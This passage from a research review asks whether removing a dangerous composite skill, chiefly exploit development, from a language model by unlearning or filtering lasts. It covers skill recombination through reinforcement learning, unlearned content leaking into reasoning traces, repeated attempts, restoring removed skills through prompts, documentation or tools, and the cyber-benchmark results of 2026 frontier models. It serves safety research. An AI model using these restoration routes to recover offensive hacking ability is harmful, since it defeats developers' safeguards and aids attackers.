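| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |

Training on pairs also raised accuracy on longer chains, from 1% to about 15% for four functions and somewhat for five.

The first row shows that having the component skills is not enough to combine them reliably. That model got single functions right about 90% of the time, so if combining them took no extra skill, it should have solved about 81% of pairs. It could also write out its reasoning at length. Most of its failures on problems with three functions came from ignoring part of the problem or misunderstanding how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model never ignored the combination, and most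 of its remaining errors came from applying a single function incorrectly.

The ability to combine also carried over to a different task. In Countdown, the model must reach a target from a few given numbers, such as 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14 is one answer). A model that had learned the string functions and two-number Countdown solved about 17% of the three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on combinations of string functions, with no Countdown problems, raised this to 35%. A model that had the same string training but had never learned two-number Countdown failed completely.

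A developer might therefore remove a composite skill, continue with ordinary reinforcement learning on maths and programming, and find that the skill has returned even though the training included no examples of it. The evidence for this is still indirect, because Yuan and colleagues did not remove a skill from a model. They also point out that real tasks divide less neatly into skills than the functions they studied.

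Other studies also found that practice in combining skills can extend to combinations that were not practised. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems so that solving one required the answer to another. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% in a 4-billion-weight model, and from 58% to 78% in a 30-billion-weight one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* adds that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. Similarly, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed at problems that needed both.

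A chain's shape and length also affect how well a model learns it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown mastered solutions that split into balanced halves earlier than long, lopsided ones, and stayed unreliable on some of the lopsided ones. Exploit development looks more like a long chain. Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to learn from. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models that started reinforcement learning directly on chains of four string functions kept a success rate below 3%. Models first trained on worked examples of combinations started at about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised that to about 50%.

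Chaining may not help when the model lacks a necessary technique. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught small models to do arithmetic with relabelled numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of steps and asked for the result, which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards. The researchers taught some models one strategy and others both, then gave all of them reinforcement learning on longer problems.

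Models that knew both strategies learned which to use and reached at least 95%. Those that knew only how to work forwards levelled off at about 60%, and those that knew only how to work backwards levelled off at about 50%. Neither group improved on the type of problem its strategy was poorly suited to. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge.

These results are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues. Reinforcement learning taught models to combine operations they knew, but it did not teach them a strategy or the Countdown basics that they lacked. Further general training could therefore restore exploit development after removal if the skill fits the components-only hypothesis. If it instead depends on special techniques, removing those techniques could have a lasting benefit. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for at most 1,000 steps,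 so their results are weak evidence about what a frontier model could discover.

### Combining facts without writing anything down

Models are much worse at combining separately learned facts when they must answer immediately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. All four models they tested, including GPT-4o, usually answered correctly if they could write out the steps. When they had to answer without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance, although they had learned both facts and had trained on similar questions about other people.

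The researchers tried to help the models combine the two facts by storing them in the right order across the network's layers, and by training the models to represent the linking person internally. Neither method worked, but the models could combine the facts silently if both had appeared in the same training document or prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one from pretraining. For example, a model taught that Kevin's favourite programming language was Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

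In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a similar failure in a small network trained on artificial facts. The lower layers found the linking item correctly, and the upper layers then had to look up a second fact about it. But for facts practised only on their own, the upper layers had learned only to output an answer that the lower layers had already found. The network did much better when the researchers reused the same weights for both steps, so the failure is not a permanent limit of networks.

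Frontier models had already improved by January 2026, when Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested them on real facts. A two-step question might ask which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The table gives the percentage of questions the models answered correctly without written reasoning.

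| | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

No model did much better than chance with four steps. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Adding them raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%, so even meaningless text can let a model do more computation. Greenblatt could not fully switch off Gemini's reasoning and warns that its scores may be too high. But stronger models have appeared since and may manage more steps.

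Exploit development takes far more than three dependent steps, so a model that rebuilt the skill by reasoning would probably still have to write down much of that reasoning. A company that runs the model itself could check the written reasoning for signs that the model is rebuilding the skill.

### Answers that disappear while the reasoning remains

Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. Older unlearning methods were designed for models that answer directly. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether these methods also work on reasoning models. They applied RMU to versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 14 billion weights, using the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge. RMU seemed to work when judged by final answers alone.

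The researchers then had another model sort the 8-billion-weight model's traces into four groups: those that were irrelevant, added related knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option, or pointed to the right answer. 19.7% of the traces fell into one of the last three groups, so some sensitive information remained. Because a related fact was enough for a trace to count, this figure is not the share of questions the model solved.

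Unlearning also damaged the ability to reason. The 14-billion-weight model did much worse on difficult mathematics and science tests after RMU, and scored zero on all of them after NPO. Such a model might fail to rebuild a skill only because it can no longer reason, and it would not meet the condition that every component ability survives. Wang and colleagues therefore extended RMU to disrupt the reasoning traces as well, while training the model on ordinary reasoning examples. They report much less leakage and strong reasoning scores.

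In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) ran a similar test with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They taught a model the answers together with reasoning traces, then tried to make it forget some of the authors. Training the model to forget only the answers left much of the information in its reasoning. Training it to forget only the reasoning worked better, because the model could no longer build the steps that led to the answer.

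Longer reasoning does not always reveal more, though. Some of their models seemed to have forgotten an author when they reasoned normally, but gave the supposedly forgotten answer when the researchers forced them to skip reasoning or cut it short. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) describes a run in which suppressing the reasoning trace raised answer accuracy to its maximum, and warns that measurements of what remains in a trace can mislead. Evaluators therefore need to test a model both with and without reasoning.

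When forgotten content appears in a reasoning trace, it may be left over from incomplete unlearning, or the model may have worked it out again. *REDaCT* (2026) makes preventing both part of the goal of unlearning. More thorough unlearning could remove leftover content, but it would not stop a model from deducing the same content from knowledge the developer wants to keep.

### How repeated attempts add up

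If removing a skill reduces a model's chance of success to 10% per attempt, at least one of 20 independent attempts will still succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). This helps an attacker only if they can tell which attempt worked. If they can't check the answers, they must pick one at random, which has a 10% chance of being right.

Exploit development is easier for a model to rebuild through repeated attempts because success is easy to check. ExploitBench checks exploits automatically, and a program can also test code or verify a mathematical proof. If each check took weeks in a laboratory, 20 attempts would take much longer.

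The 88% figure also assumes that every task has the same 10% chance of success. If some tasks are harder than others, repeated attempts help less, as these invented cases show.

| How the 10% average comes about | One attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 10% chance | 10% | 88% |
| Half the tasks have a 20% chance, the others none | 10% | 49% |
| A tenth of the tasks always succeed, the others never | 10% | 10% |

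The last row is the result a developer would hope for after removing an essential technique. A model that lacks the technique and can't work it out will fail for the same reason on every attempt. Experiments also show limits to repeated sampling. On chains of five string functions, Yuan and colleagues' trained model led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with roughly 1,000, so extra attempts did not make up for the starting model's weakness at combining functions. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports a similar result for simplifying logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, 16 attempts were enough to reach efficient solutions that the original model rarely found in 1,024.

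If a failed attempt produces an error message, the model can use it in the next attempt, so its chance of success may also rise each time.

Checking the intermediate steps helps even more. In the earlier five-step example, lowering the success rate of every component from 95% to 63% reduced success on the whole task from 77% to 10%. Suppose the model can check each step and try it up to three times, with independent attempts. It then completes each step with probability 1 − 0.37³, or about 95%, and the whole task about 77% of the time, as it did before the removal.

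This also affects how many trials an evaluator needs. A model with a 3% chance of success per attempt will fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time, so 100 failures don't rule out a 3% success rate. Yet with 20 independent attempts and a reliable way to check them, the same model would succeed about 46% of the time. To keep the chance of any success in 20 attempts below 10%, a removal method would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 0.5%.

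### Testing removal and reasoning together

A direct test would remove a composite skill, confirm that each component survived, and then give the model ample time to reason. None of the experiments above does all three. Wu and colleagues removed facts but did not ask the models to deduce them, and Yuan and colleagues taught models to combine skills without removing any. Wang and colleagues let models reason after unlearning, but they tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions and found that the models had become worse at reasoning.

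The string functions would suit such a test. Researchers could train a model to combine functions from two groups, then make it unlearn combinations from one group only. They would check that it could still apply every function separately and combine functions from the other group. They would then test it on the unlearned combinations, allowing it long reasoning and many attempts.

Yuan and colleagues' model solved 64% of the function pairs in the test group, although it had never practised combining those functions. This suggests that a model should still reach about that level after unlearning if it keeps both the single functions and the general ability to combine them. A much lower score, even with long reasoning and many attempts, would suggest that unlearning had damaged one of those abilities or stopped the model from using them on these functions.

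## Can the context supply what was removed?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models did not discover a strategy they had never learned, but a user could describe the strategy in the prompt. In-context learning might then restore the skill for as long as the description stays in the prompt. A document that the model retrieves can also supply the missing material, or a software tool can do the part the model can't.

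In the earlier five-step example, lowering the success rate of the skill-specific part to 13% cut success on the whole task from 77% to 10%. Because the removal left the components intact, a document that raised the rate for that part to 90% would bring success on the whole task back to about 70%.

### Why perfect unlearning would not be enough

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this problem affects every unlearning method, including a perfect one. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are its smallest units, and theorems, which follow from the axioms. Their example has six axioms (ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops) and three theorems:

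- Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat.
- A cat that is big and striped is a tiger.
- Something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

Suppose a developer doesn't want a model to reason about tigers and removes the second theorem completely. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, and the other features for cats. A user can therefore restore the concept by writing that a tiger is a big, striped cat, or by giving that description an invented name.

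Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". If M is the original model, M′ the unlearned one and x a request about the forbidden subject, they argue that a user can find some additional text p for which

M(x) ≈ M′(p + x)

Neither exact unlearning nor data filtering prevents the context from supplying what was removed, because a model that never trained on the forget set can still use a definition of a tiger given in the prompt. This argument does not cover unlearning for privacy, because someone who can type a person's address into a prompt already has the address.

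Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers still need content filtering, both for the requests that go into a model and for the answers that come out. They expect these filters to be imperfect too, because the same request can be harmful in one context and harmless in another. They also consider teaching a model that certain subjects are off limits. Developers would then have to foresee the harmful uses, and a malicious user may learn from a refusal which ideas are worth pursuing.

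### How much text the missing part takes

The paper contains no experiments, and its argument depends on p being short enough to write down and fit in a prompt. One sentence is enough for the tiger because the example defines every theorem entirely in terms of axioms the model still has. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that models can't perfectly solve some tasks from a description alone.

A composite skill may be one of those tasks, depending on what it consists of. Under the components-only hypothesis, p can be empty, since the model lacks nothing. Under the specific-part hypothesis, p must contain the special facts or techniques. If the model has lost dedicated machinery, p can list the steps, but the model must then carry them out one at a time. Practice in combining abilities is the hardest of these to put into words.

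The context needs to hold only the text that a single task requires, which may be far shorter than everything written on the subject. The texts that O'Brien and colleagues used to retrain their filtered models total about 150 million tokens, over a thousand times as much as a 128,000-token prompt can hold. But a question about one scientific paper may need only that paper's abstract, and a search tool can fetch a different document for each question.

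In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) measured how well a description can replace missing information about software. In their simplest experiment, a model had to report five settings whose values it could learn only from the description. When the description contained one, three or five of the values, the model got that many right. A 664-word description worked no better than a 38-word one with the same facts.

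Working code was harder to convey. One model described a file from SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, and another rewrote the file from that description. Across 11 files, the new code passed an average of 32% of the original tests. The only file that passed every test in every run had 48 lines, and its description was about one and a half times as long as the code. Four longer files passed no tests, and their descriptions were less than half as long as the code. Some descriptions left out exact text or a rule that the code had to follow. In the larger files, one error in the new code could also stop every test from running.

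Longer files are harder to rewrite anyway, so the length of the descriptions may not explain the whole difference. But Arman and Molybog later found better instructions for the describing model, which led to perfect scores and also worked on new files, so the earlier descriptions had evidently left out too much. If someone had to describe an exploit in that much detail, using nearly as much text as the finished program, the model would add little.

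### Answering biology questions with the paper at hand

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use biological information not learned in training. They took 1,000 abstracts of the kind they had withheld and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about them. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. They gave each model a closed-book test, with only the question in the prompt, and an open-book test, with the abstract added.

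The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test but did almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap remained because a model does best when it can combine the abstract with its own knowledge. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights without affecting the models' ability to read about them.

This is strong evidence that a prompt can supply missing facts, but much weaker evidence that it can supply missing skills. The researchers designed the questions so that the abstract was enough to answer them, and they compare the open-book test to a search that always finds the right passage and never returns anything misleading. Answering a question about a paper is also much easier than doing the work it describes. The models were small and had no training in following instructions, so even the unfiltered model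 would probably have failed at a long technical task.

Circuit breaking did make filtered models do badly on the open-book test, even though the answer was in the prompt. It is a kind of post-training that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations when it processes text on the target subject. But O'Brien and colleagues found that no model withstood fine-tuning followed by the open-book test. If circuit breaking were used against exploit development, it could also disrupt ordinary debugging, as RMU could.

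### Learning a new programming language from its manual

Programming in a new language is a harmless stand-in for a composite skill that has lost its skill-specific part. The model can already design algorithms and write programs, but it doesn't know the language's grammar or built-in functions.

In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three models on Cangjie, a general-purpose programming language that Huawei released in June 2024. They translated 155 problems from HumanEval, a standard Python test, into Cangjie and gave them to the models under four conditions. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

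| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 3 | 8 | 45 |
| One search of the documentation | 40 | 46 | 59 |
| Up to five searches | 47 | 53 | 66 |
| Documentation and running code | 63 | 74 | 82 |

In the last condition, the models had up to 15 turns to browse the documentation, run code and check their answers against public tests. Their scores came from a separate set of private tests.

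Claude Sonnet 4.5 had evidently learned some Cangjie in training, but the other two models had learned very little. For those two, the documentation alone supplied much of what was missing. When Sonnet could also run code, its score came close to the 85–95% that *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports for leading models on HumanEval and a similar test in mainstream languages.

Running code was important to the improvement. When Qwen3-Max had all the documentation tools but could not run or submit code, it solved 54% of the problems, barely more than with five searches. Some of the extra 20 points must come from several attempts at each problem. But the model's main difficulty was the language itself. With five searches, about 90% of its failed programs did not compile, and error messages could show it which parts of the language it had misunderstood.

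Shen and colleagues also report a score of 35% for a model with 6.7 billion weights that developers had trained specifically on Cangjie. The comparison shows that someone with access to a strong general model may be able to supply documentation instead of retraining. It doesn't show that documentation works better than training, because the trained model was older and much smaller. An evaluator who measures only how much training it takes to relearn the skill would miss the possibility of recovering it through documentation.

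### When a manual is not enough

Sharma and Chopra chose five languages that, unlike Cangjie, work quite differently from other modern languages. In Brainfuck, programs are built from eight commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. They gave five frontier models full documentation in the prompt and 80 problems that the best models could all solve in Python.

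No model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of the five languages, and every solved problem came from the easiest of four levels. Adding three worked examples raised the scores by less than one percentage point on average. The best score came from a method that showed the model the errors and let it revise its program up to five times. Giving the model eight independent attempts helped little, as one would expect if it lacked something that every attempt required.

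The errors differed between languages. In Whitespace and the two other rarest languages, 70–100% of GPT-5.4's programs failed before they could start, so the model had not learned the grammar from the documentation. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, more of its programs ran but did the wrong thing. The model could write the commands but had trouble turning an algorithm into them. That ability probably comes with practice, although these languages are designed to be difficult and would be slow work even for an experienced programmer.

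In a conference abstract for *EsoLang-Bench*, the researchers argue that in-context learning mainly activates what a model learned in training. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) found that a few similar solved problems could greatly improve accuracy, which fits this explanation. Sharma and Chopra report that accuracy in that study rose from 16.7% to 30.8% on Pyth, a language based on Python. If in-context learning does mainly activate existing knowledge, a prompt should help an unlearned model more than a filtered one, because the unlearned model may still have old knowledge to activate.

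Better tools changed the results greatly. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, a follow-up from June 2026, tested six coding agents on four of the languages. Their scores spanned 88 percentage points, so the best agent must have solved at least 88% of the problems. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strong agents made up for their lack of practice by using their existing skill in Python. They wrote Python programs that generated the difficult code, then debugged those programs. When the researchers forbade this, performance fell sharply.

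Weaker agents gained little from more chances to run code or from written advice based on the successful strategy. But two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, improved sharply when they received Python helper code from a stronger agent's work, even though the code contained no solutions to the problems. A third, Claude Haiku 4.5, still did badly.

So a tool can sometimes supply what a document can't. Written advice did not give the weaker agents the stronger agent's practice, but the helper code let two of them use the results of that practice. An evaluator who gives a model only manuals may conclude too early that a removed skill can't return.

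### Needing outside help as a barrier

A model that needs outside material is harder to misuse than one that doesn't, but how much harder depends on who can get the material. O'Brien and colleagues point out that when people can search for harmful information themselves, a model that searches for it may give them little extra help.

This is a good argument about their biology questions, which a non-expert could answer by reading the abstract, but it is weaker for composite skills. Anyone can read the Cangjie manual, but someone who has never programmed could not use it to solve the problems in Shen and colleagues' test. The model contributes the programming ability, which is one of the components a careful removal would preserve. An attacker who has exploit tutorials but can't program would similarly gain a lot from a model that can.

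A company that runs the model on its own servers can check prompts and retrieved documents, as Shumailov and colleagues recommend. A filter for exploit development would have to separate attack tutorials from the bug reports and debugger manuals that programmers need. The company could also control access to the outside material the model needs. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a database that the model can search only when working for trusted users. Security professionals could then use this knowledge without the company maintaining a second, unfiltered model.

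Neither measure works for a model whose weights are public, because users can run it themselves and give it any document they have. Plenty of writing on exploit development is public. Unpublished techniques are harder to supply this way. A model that lacked the undocumented technique Mythos Preview used, for example, would have had to work it out itself.

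## What do frontier models show about exploit development?

Researchers have mostly tried unlearning, filtering and routing on models that probably could not have developed a working exploit. Frontier models, the strongest that companies have built, can now develop one. Anthropic and OpenAI released several in 2026, and Anthropic treated security skills differently in some of its models than in others. These releases involve the real skill rather than a stand-in such as chess or Python, but they weren't controlled experiments, because the models differ in many ways at once.

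### The jump in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Cheng and colleagues cite the model's skill at exploit development as one of the main reasons for limiting access. They were most concerned that it could both build primitives from a flaw and combine them into a complete attack.

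ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 flaws, all since repaired, in open-source programs, the V8 engine and the Linux operating system. The model receives a flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to use them to run unauthorised code. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks using the intended flaw, compared with 15 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the final tier for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached that tier for any flaw with the standard software. One other model reached it for two flaws when run with its developer's own software.

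Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a striking leap on many benchmarks besides those for exploit development. On SWE-bench Pro, which asks models to make changes to real software, Mythos Preview solved 77.8% of the tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 53.4%. Better programming could explain much of the leap in exploit development, because an exploit takes several steps and their success rates multiply. If an exploit took six independent steps, each as hard as one of these programming tasks, the two models would succeed about 22% and 2.3% of the time. On ExploitGym they succeeded 17% and 1.7% of the time. This calculation uses six steps only because that number roughly fits the results, and the steps of an exploit are not ordinary programming tasks. Still, a tenfold gain in exploits does not necessarily mean that a model has learned something specific to security.

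OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a level similar to Mythos Preview's on some tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave models expert-level exercises that required breaking into a deliberately flawed system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. According to the news site gentic.news, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, while GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that the Institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three.

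According to the same report, the Institute sees these skills as emerging from general progress in AI. Two companies' models reached similar scores at around the same time, which is consistent with that view. The similar scores could also be explained by both companies training their models on security tasks, and neither has published its training data.

The near-tie was partly due to timing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some early comparisons with GPT-5.5 used the weaker of Mythos Preview's two versions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. On that index, the released version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. These estimates are uncertain, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview. In the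 Institute's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index measure exploit development. The evidence that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program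 for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools.

Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that the clear advance was in exploiting them. If so, the two skills developed at different times, although they share most of their components. It is still unclear whether exploit development requires an additional ability or only greater reliability in the same ones.

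### An attempt to hold the skill back

During training, Anthropic tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's offensive security abilities in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that Opus 4.7 was less advanced than Mythos Preview in this area, and that Anthropic used it to test new safeguards before releasing Mythos-class models more widely.

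The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview is weak evidence of whether the effort worked, because Mythos Preview was stronger at nearly everything. Opus 4.6 is a better comparison. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce 1,507 known flaws from their descriptions, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Opus 4.6 about 74%. The difference is about 14 flaws, which could easily be chance. But Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 on difficult coding tasks, according to an Anthropic statement relayed in HEAL Security's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.7 with Automated Real-Time Cybersecurity Safeguards*.

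A partly successful reduction would produce a flat security score alongside rising coding ability. However, CyberGym only requires a model to cause a crash, which is an early stage of exploit development. The benchmark may also have had little room left to show progress. Epoch AI suspects that the best models already score about as high as its design allows, although Mythos Preview scored 83.1%.

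In a test closer to real exploitation, however, Opus 4.7 did better than its predecessor on at least one smart contract, a program that holds and transfers cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues asked models to find and exploit flaws in these contracts in a simulation based on 12 real thefts from 2026. Mythos Preview exploited every contract, including one that no other model except Opus 4.7 managed to exploit. Cheng and colleagues also describe a single steep upward trend in the value of the simulated thefts across Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, and do not mention Opus 4.7 falling below it.

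These results show at most a modest reduction. The attempt to reduce the skill may still have had an effect, since Opus 4.7 might have scored much higher without it. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way except for that attempt.

### Opus 5 finds flaws better than it exploits them

Anthropic did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks, and did not report trying to weaken its security skills. In the system card for the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also attributes that model's security skill to its general abilities "rather than targeted training". Sonnet 5 completed no exploits on ExploitBench, while Opus 5 completed 99. Leaving out security training therefore does not limit the skill to any particular level.

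The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The scores come from Anthropic's tests with safeguards switched off. The last column shows Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 as a share of Mythos 5's gain over Opus 4.8.

| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with a non-zero score | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
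| Firefox, at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench, average flags out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | about 47% | about 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

OSS-Fuzz is an internal test that covers about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model must find a flaw without hints and develop it as far as it can. A crash scores 0.2, and full control of the program's execution scores 1. In the Firefox test, the model starts from 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 found in version 147 of the browser, and makes five attempts with each group. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a whole operation in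 a simulated network, including recovering from its own mistakes.

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but was furthest behind at completing exploits. The Firefox results show this most clearly. Among attempts that earned at least partial credit, Mythos 5 completed the exploit in 221 of 225, Opus 5 in 131 of 218, and Opus 4.8 in 22 of 172.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may both score about 80% on OSS-Fuzz because the remaining targets are too hard for any current model, in which case the test would hide any difference in their ability to find flaws. The gap between 4 and 13 complete exploits on the same test could also be partly luck. If two equally good models produced 17 complete exploits between them, the split would be at least this uneven about 5% of the time.

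Opus 5's high partial scores on the Firefox test are better evidence that it can begin an exploit than that it can find a flaw, because the model receives the crashes at the start and partial credit requires some control over the program. Anthropic nevertheless says the test also shows that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws.

The UK AI Security Institute tested an earlier snapshot of the model and found a much smaller gap, judging that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones" in eight of ten attempts. In "Doing Life", a newer simulation that adds basic defences such as antivirus software, it got as far as step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. It did not solve "Cooling Tower".

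These results and Anthropic's can both be right, because the tests measure different skills. The Institute builds its simulated networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can get far in such a network by recognising weaknesses and combining known steps. The Firefox and ExploitBench tests require the model to build a new exploit for one difficult piece of software, which is where Opus 5 fell behind. The Institute's networks also had no human defenders, so the results show little about how either model would do against a well-protected company.

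### A missing part or a weaker component?

Opus 5 was about as capable as Mythos 5 overall. It scored slightly higher on Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. It also beat Mythos 5 on several AI research tasks, such as speeding up a program for a graphics chip. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes it as the best model available on some tests of coding and knowledge work, but behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity.

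The two models therefore had similar general ability but very different success at full exploits, as the specific-part hypothesis predicts. Mythos 5 might have had special techniques, or practice in combining its abilities, that Opus 5 lacked. But these results don't rule out the components-only hypothesis, because overall indexes are too coarse to show that every component was equal. If a Firefox exploit took ten independent steps, success rates of 94% per step for Opus 5 and 99% for Mythos 5 would produce their actual scores. A five-point difference in one kind of reasoning would hardly show in an average over many benchmarks.

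There may be such a difference in programming. In one of Anthropic's research tasks, the model has to build a compiler for an unfamiliar language. Opus 5 passed 81% of the harder tests, compared with 85% for Mythos 5. Exploiting V8 or Firefox's JavaScript engine takes similar knowledge of how programs become instructions for a processor. A small gap on one task is weak evidence, but an evaluator would need to measure this kind of component skill separately.

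Model size may also matter. Anthropic does not publish how large its models are, but it sells Opus 5 at half the price of Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 is the larger model, it may have memorized more of the rare techniques in its training text. Its skill-specific part would then be larger even if neither model had any extra security training.

The comparison would show the effect of security training only if Mythos 5 had received that training and Opus 5 had not. The cybersecurity chapter of the Opus 5 card gives both models' scores but does not describe how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. The contrast may also have been less deliberate than news coverage suggested. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weaker exploit development as an intended result of avoiding direct training on offensive tasks, but the card says only that any skill probably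 came from general improvement.

Opus 5 was also not filtered in the way the models in the chess and biology experiments were. Its developer, Anthropic, omitted one source of the skill and left others in place. The training data included public web pages, private datasets and text written by other models. Anthropic says it cleaned and filtered this material, but does not say it removed writing about security. Ordinary programming practice would also have taught the model a good deal about crashes and memory errors.

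Opus 5 also can't show whether removal works, because it never had the missing part of the skill. There was nothing to remove and no earlier score to compare with.

The ExploitBench results provide a small test of whether extra effort can make up for what the model lacked. In one version of the test, the software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early. Its average rose from 9.62 flags to 10.14, still below the 10.80 of Mythos 5 under the same conditions. Anthropic did not report testing whether manuals or other technical documents would help more.

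Anthropic also ran most of these tests itself, and some are easier to trust than others. ExploitBench comes from outside researchers and is graded automatically, so its scores depend little on judgement. OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox test are not fully public. On ExploitGym, a language model judges whether an exploit used the intended flaw, and in Anthropic's tests the model that wrote the exploit was also the judge. Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 on ExploitGym within a two-hour limit, but an independent judge would make that result more convincing.

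### Two months later

Mythos 5.1, an updated version, extended the lead. It did substantially better than Opus 5 on nearly every security test, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox and ExploitGym, according to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, 60 days after Opus 5. Its system card says that the model met or exceeded both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation it reports, so the clear gap seen in July was gone on these tests. Anthropic also says it saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of offensive capability.

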